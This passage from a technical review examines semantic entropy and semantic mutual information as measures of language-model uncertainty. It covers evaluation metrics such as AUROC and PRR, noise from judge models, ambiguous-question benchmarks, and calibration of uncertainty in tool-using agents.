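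Taparia and colleagues give an example that none of the scores could resolve. Asked for Walter Matthau's first film, Gemma consistently answered *The Gangster*, while the reference answer is *The Kentuckian*. Taparia and colleagues suggest that "first" might be ambiguous or that the model might not know the answer, but its consistent answers are not evidence for either explanation.

The input and decoding scores were more useful together. On TriviaQA, the error rate was 17% when both were low and 83% when both were high. The mathematics results are harder to interpret because two of Gemma's scores were well below chance and the paper gives two different rules for deciding whether an answer is correct.

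Taparia and colleagues point out that their three scores don't add up to a total. Varying the readings and the models together would give terms that do. The chain rule splits the entropy of the pooled answers into

$$H(C \mid x) = I(C;Z \mid x) + I(C;\Theta \mid Z, x) + H(C \mid Z, \Theta, x)$$

The three terms measure disagreement between readings, disagreement between models about the same reading, and the remaining variation in one model's answers to one reading. Suppose two models both name Argentina for the men's tournament. Their pooled answers for the women's tournament are half Spain and half England, which can happen in two ways.

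| Answers about the women's tournament | Between readings | Between models | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model names Spain and England equally often | 0.693 | 0 | 0.347 |
| One model always names Spain, the other England | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0 |

The between-readings term is 0.693 in both rows and supports asking the user which tournament they mean. The between-models term in the second row supports looking up the winner. A search would help just as much in the first row, but the formula can't show this, because the remaining term would be the same if the clarified question still had two correct answers. The method also takes a lot of computation, since five readings, five models and ten answers for each combination come to 250 answers per question.

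## Testing whether the scores mean what they claim

A score can predict which answers are wrong even if its parts don't measure ambiguity and missing knowledge. Most experiments on semantic uncertainty test just error prediction, because that requires only questions with known answers. Testing whether the parts separate ambiguity from missing knowledge also requires knowing why a model is uncertain about each question, which is much harder to arrange.

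### Grading an error predictor

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks wrong answers against right ones, so doubling every score doesn't change the AUROC. A risk–coverage curve describes a system that answers only the questions with the lowest uncertainty. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) condenses a similar curve into one number. If $A$ is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions rejected, then

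$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A random order gives 0, and an order that rejects every wrong answer before any right one gives 1.

Calibration means that confidence matches the frequency of success, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Semantic mutual information is measured in nats, so testing its calibration requires first converting it into a probability of error.

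The table shows invented scores for six questions. An answer to an ambiguous question counts as wrong here if the user meant something else.

| Question | Source of uncertainty | Answer | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | None | Right | 0.02 |
| Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? | None | Right | 0.05 |
| Who won the cup? | Ambiguity | Wrong | 0.30 |
| When is this person's birthday? | Missing knowledge | Wrong | 0.35 |
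| Which protein variant does this drug target? | Missing knowledge | Wrong | 0.45 |
| When did the first Harry Potter film come out? | Ambiguity | Wrong | 0.50 |

Every wrong answer has a higher score than every right one, so the AUROC and PRR for errors are both 1. A system that answers only the two questions with the lowest scores makes no mistakes, and one that answers the lowest three gets one wrong. But the AUROC for telling missing knowledge from ambiguity is 0.5, no better than chance. The score would also be badly calibrated as a probability of error, because all the answers with scores from 0.30 to 0.50 are wrong.

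Separating missing knowledge from ambiguity more accurately can make error prediction worse. If both ambiguous questions scored 0.01, the AUROC for that separation would rise to 1, but the AUROC for errors would fall to 0.5.

### Who decides what is correct

All these metrics need labels that mark answers as right or wrong. Liang and colleagues distinguish three parts of an evaluation: the target, such as correctness or faithfulness to a supplied text; the criterion used to decide whether an answer meets the target; and the metric used to summarise the results. They note that papers often don't state their criterion and compare results based on different criteria.

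Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, studied how much this matters. Some criteria count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, while others ask a language model to judge. If a judge flips each label at random with probability $q$, they give the resulting AUROC as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2q)\,\text{AUROC} + q$$

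When half the answers are wrong, flipping 10% of the correctness labels at random lowers an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so their order stays the same on average. If only 10% of the answers are wrong, the same noise lowers 0.80 to about 0.65, because half of the answers that the judge marks as wrong are actually right.

Systematic mistakes are worse because they favour some methods over others. For example, a judge that tends to reject long answers helps any score that rises with length. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the judging criterion that gave each of 14 scores its best results. With its best criterion, semantic entropy ranked in the top three on 33% of datasets, up from 12.5%. A score based only on the least likely token rose from 12.5% to 50%.

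One recommendation is to compute AUROC separately for several judges and prompts, then average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance could reach 0.04, as large as many of the differences between published methods. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit. Some tests don't need judges. A program can check code against unit tests. It can also shuffle more and more of the words in a passage and check whether uncertainty about questions on the passage rises.

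Semantic measures have another problem if the same model both groups the answers and grades them. Suppose the model wrongly treats Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens as different people. It then splits one meaning into two clusters, which raises the uncertainty. If it also marks a correct answer as wrong for the same reason, the measure appears to have predicted an error that never happened.

### Ambiguity in error prediction

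Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether knowing that a question is ambiguous helps predict errors. For five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they trained small networks to predict errors from six uncertainty scores, separately and together. One version used separate networks for ambiguous and clear questions, distinguished either by the dataset's labels or by a classifier's estimate of ambiguity. The table shows this version's PRR for Qwen3-14B.

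| Dataset | Input | No ambiguity information | Dataset labels | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA | All six scores | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA | All six scores | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Surprisingly, predicted ambiguity helped semantic entropy more than the labels did. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label, but the classifier may also have learned to recognise difficult questions. For the iterative-prompting score on TriviaQA, predicted ambiguity raised the PRR from 0.204 to 0.568, while the labels lowered it slightly, to 0.196. Such a large gain from predicted ambiguity, with none from the labels, suggests that the prediction carries information about errors that has little to do with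 ambiguity. The gains with dataset labels are better evidence, but they are small. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also chose their settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used to report results, which may inflate those results.

The TriviaQA labels are doubtful too, because a language model produced them. According to the paper, about 16% of the questions are ambiguous, but its accuracy figures imply that the labels mark nearly half as ambiguous.

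The grading accepted any valid answer to an ambiguous question. In an extreme case, a set of 100 yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, both "yes" and "no" counted as correct for the ambiguous questions. The ambiguity label therefore guaranteed a correct answer, and adding it to semantic entropy raised the PRR from 0.086 to 0.968.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, used the opposite rule for underspecified questions and accepted only a request for clarification. They built 539 sets of three related questions. The first has a single answer, the second has several valid answers, and the third leaves out information needed to answer it. For example, the first might ask which faction supported the king in the English Civil War, the second might ask for one of the war's two main factions, and the third might ask which faction supported "him". GPT-5 wrote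 the questions and people checked them.

The experiment tested 16 scores on five models. The table gives the average PRR for four of them. Semantic density measures how closely an answer's meaning matches the meanings of other likely answers.

| Score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | Clear and underspecified questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
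| Entropy over strings | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 scores did worse when something besides missing knowledge also caused uncertainty. A model looks too uncertain when a question has several valid answers. If it knows ten desert animals and names each equally often, its semantic entropy is 2.303 even though it never makes a mistake. Underspecified questions tend to make a model look too certain, because models usually chose one reading and almost never asked for clarification. These errors go in opposite directions, so one threshold can't correct both. None of the 16 scores measured disagreement between models.

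*MAQA* (2024) found that moving from single-answer to multiple-answer questions lowered AUROC much more on its own world-knowledge questions than on AmbigQA. It attributes the difference to AmbigQA's questions, most of which ask for only one answer even if their wording is ambiguous. Results on one kind of "ambiguous" question therefore may not apply to another.

### A direct test of semantic mutual information

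Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested whether mutual information over meanings tracks missing knowledge when a question has several valid answers. They define a model's epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence from the true distribution of answers, $p^*$, to the model's distribution:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_c p^*(c)\log p(c)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{D(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

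If only one answer is right, high mutual information guarantees a large error. Suppose two models each put all their probability on a different answer. Their average gives each answer 0.5, so the mutual information is log 2, or 0.693, and the epistemic uncertainty of the average is also 0.693 whichever answer is right. With several valid answers, high mutual information no longer guarantees a large error. When asked to name a princess in *Frozen*, one model might always answer Elsa and the other Anna. The mutual information is still 0.693, but if $p^*$ also gives each answer 0.5, the average matches it exactly and has zero epistemic uncertainty.

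To estimate $p^*$, Tomov and colleagues counted how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the subject of the question. For the *Frozen* question, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Counts from other text collections gave similar distributions. They did this for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and called the new sets MAQA∗ and AmbigQA∗.

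The ensemble consisted of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Each model gave 30 answers, and all three shared the same clusters. The table shows the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the higher epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover different models, with and without training to follow instructions.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA∗ | AmbigQA∗ |
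|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Semantic entropy of one model | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Small network trained on hidden states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Semantic mutual information worked well on TriviaQA but was no better than chance on MAQA∗. This is evidence against the idea that it isolates missing knowledge.

Part of the failure may come from the definition of epistemic uncertainty. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, but its distribution differs from the Wikipedia counts. Because Tomov and colleagues give unsampled answers a probability of 0.01, its epistemic uncertainty is nearly 0.9 nats. This case is common because the instruction-tuned models usually gave the same answer every time. A user who wants one princess doesn't need the model to name Anna a third of the time. The experiment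 shows that mutual information doesn't track distance from the answer distribution, but the result could be different in a test that defines "knowing" as being able to give a valid answer.

The paper's formula for estimating the models' probabilities may add another error. It weights each sampled string by its probability, even though likely strings already appear more often in the sample. Taken literally, it would turn a model's correct probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 into about 0.8 and 0.2.

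Semantic entropy also became less informative on MAQA∗ as models grew. For Gemma models, its score fell from 0.69 at 1 billion parameters to 0.52 at 27 billion, while on TriviaQA it rose from 0.78 to 0.93. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often give varied answers because they don't know any valid ones. Larger models know more valid answers, so variation in their answers is a weaker sign of ignorance.

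### Where to look inside the model

Measuring uncertainty over meanings may discard useful evidence. Liang and colleagues distinguish four places to observe uncertainty: the updates made by each network component, the resulting hidden states, the token probabilities, and the distribution over meanings. Each follows from the one before, so they order them by how much information they carry. They illustrate the difference with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the small model mentioned earlier. Its answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, but its hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty. On a question about opinions, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, although all the answers took the same position.

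Meanings suit the opinion question and hidden states suit the mathematics question, but information in a hidden state is useful only if a method can extract it. Tomov and colleagues' networks had access to hidden states and still did only slightly better than chance on MAQA∗.

Liang and colleagues also stress that whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on which outputs count as different. For instance, if one model always answers "Paris" and another always answers "It's Paris", they produce different strings with the same meaning.

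### Removing and supplying facts

Questions with several known answers test whether the epistemic term stays low when models know those answers, but researchers also have to test whether it rises when models don't. They could train an ensemble on texts about invented people and films. The texts would include some people's birthdays, omit others, and give several release dates for each film. Semantic mutual information should be high for the omitted birthdays and low for the included birthdays and the release dates. The test would also reveal the weakness described earlier, in which models appear to agree because they all spread their guesses evenly over the year.

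Another test supplies the missing fact and measures the terms again. If five models each give a different birthday with high confidence, adding a sentence with the correct date to the prompt should bring their mutual information close to zero, while adding an unrelated sentence about the same person should not. For the Harry Potter question, adding a list of release dates by country should leave the aleatoric term high, because the user still hasn't named a country. A false birthday would probably make the models agree too, so this test shows whether the added information resolves their disagreement, not whether their answers are correct.

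None of the studies of semantic measures described so far trained models on data with some answers left out. Nan and colleagues supplied missing facts, but they measured accuracy rather than the epistemic term. The evidence on semantic mutual information therefore comes mostly from tests of error prediction and from questions with several answers.

### Uncertainty outside the parameters

Supplying a fact is one example of a more general idea. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* argues that uncertainty is epistemic if an available experiment can reduce it. The experiment could be a question to the user, a search or a different prompt. If $C$ is the text that the experiment adds to the prompt, the reducible part is

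$$H\big(P(Y\mid x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{C}\big[H\big(P(Y\mid x, C)\big)\big]$$

By this definition, ambiguity is epistemic whenever the system can ask the user to clarify. The paper therefore criticises Hou and colleagues for calling ambiguity aleatoric while proposing to reduce it through clarification. A system could also use the same formula to compare possible actions and choose the one that reduces uncertainty most.

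This is a good way to choose what to do next, but it makes the labels depend on the system's tools. Uncertainty about a birthday would be epistemic for a model with a search engine and might be aleatoric for the same model without one.

The formula can also give a negative "reducible" uncertainty, because a language model's answers to the original question need not match its pooled answers to the clarified versions. Suppose a model always answers "Argentina" to "Who won the cup?" and to the same question about the men's tournament, but is evenly split between Spain and England when the user specifies the women's tournament. If both tournaments are equally likely, the entropy is zero before clarification and 0.347 on average afterwards, so the reducible uncertainty is −0.347. Hou and colleagues avoid this by computing the initial entropy from the pooled answers to the clarified questions.

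Language model agents, which plan, call tools and use the results to choose their next step, have further sources of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) classify 120 papers by the source of the uncertainty, the method for estimating it and the stage of the agent's work. They point out that some of the uncertainty comes from noisy tools and changing environments, so it can't be measured by examining the model alone.

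When a model uses a search tool, its uncertainty doesn't always divide clearly into epistemic and aleatoric parts. If the tool returns the same outdated page to five models, they may all give the same wrong answer, in which case their mutual information will be zero. If it returns a different page each time, one model's answers may vary, which looks like aleatoric uncertainty. But the system could reduce that uncertainty by checking a better source, without asking the user or changing the model.

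Confidence in individual steps is also a poor guide to whether an agent will complete the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and its confidence is perfectly calibrated at each one, so that it states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. It will complete all ten steps correctly only about 60% of the time if the errors are independent, but 95% of the time if they all occur in the same 5% of runs.

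Lin and colleagues measured the calibration of four models at several checkpoints during tasks of up to 50 steps. They found that errors at different steps were related, and that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number. Combining all the checkpoints could hide overconfidence that appeared late in a task. A semantic score for an agent's final answer may come too late, because the agent may already have taken a harmful action.

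### A checklist for reported values

The table lists what to look for when a paper reports semantic mutual information.

| What to check | What a convincing report includes |
|---|---|
| The partition | One set of clusters for all the models' answers, a rule for refusals, and a hand check that includes short answers paired with long ones |
| The models or prompts varied | Their weights, and a reason to think that differences between them reflect missing knowledge or different readings, not style |
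| Samples per model | The same number from each model or a correction for unequal numbers, and a check that the results hold with more samples |
| Bias | The value for several copies of one model, or after shuffling the answers between models |
| Single-member baselines | Results for every member alone, including the best one, with as many answers as the whole ensemble produced |
| The disagreement term alone | Its AUROC or PRR for errors, separate from total entropy, and its results on questions where the source of uncertainty is known |
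| Cost | The number of models, generated answers and comparisons per question, next to a cheaper method such as one model's semantic entropy |
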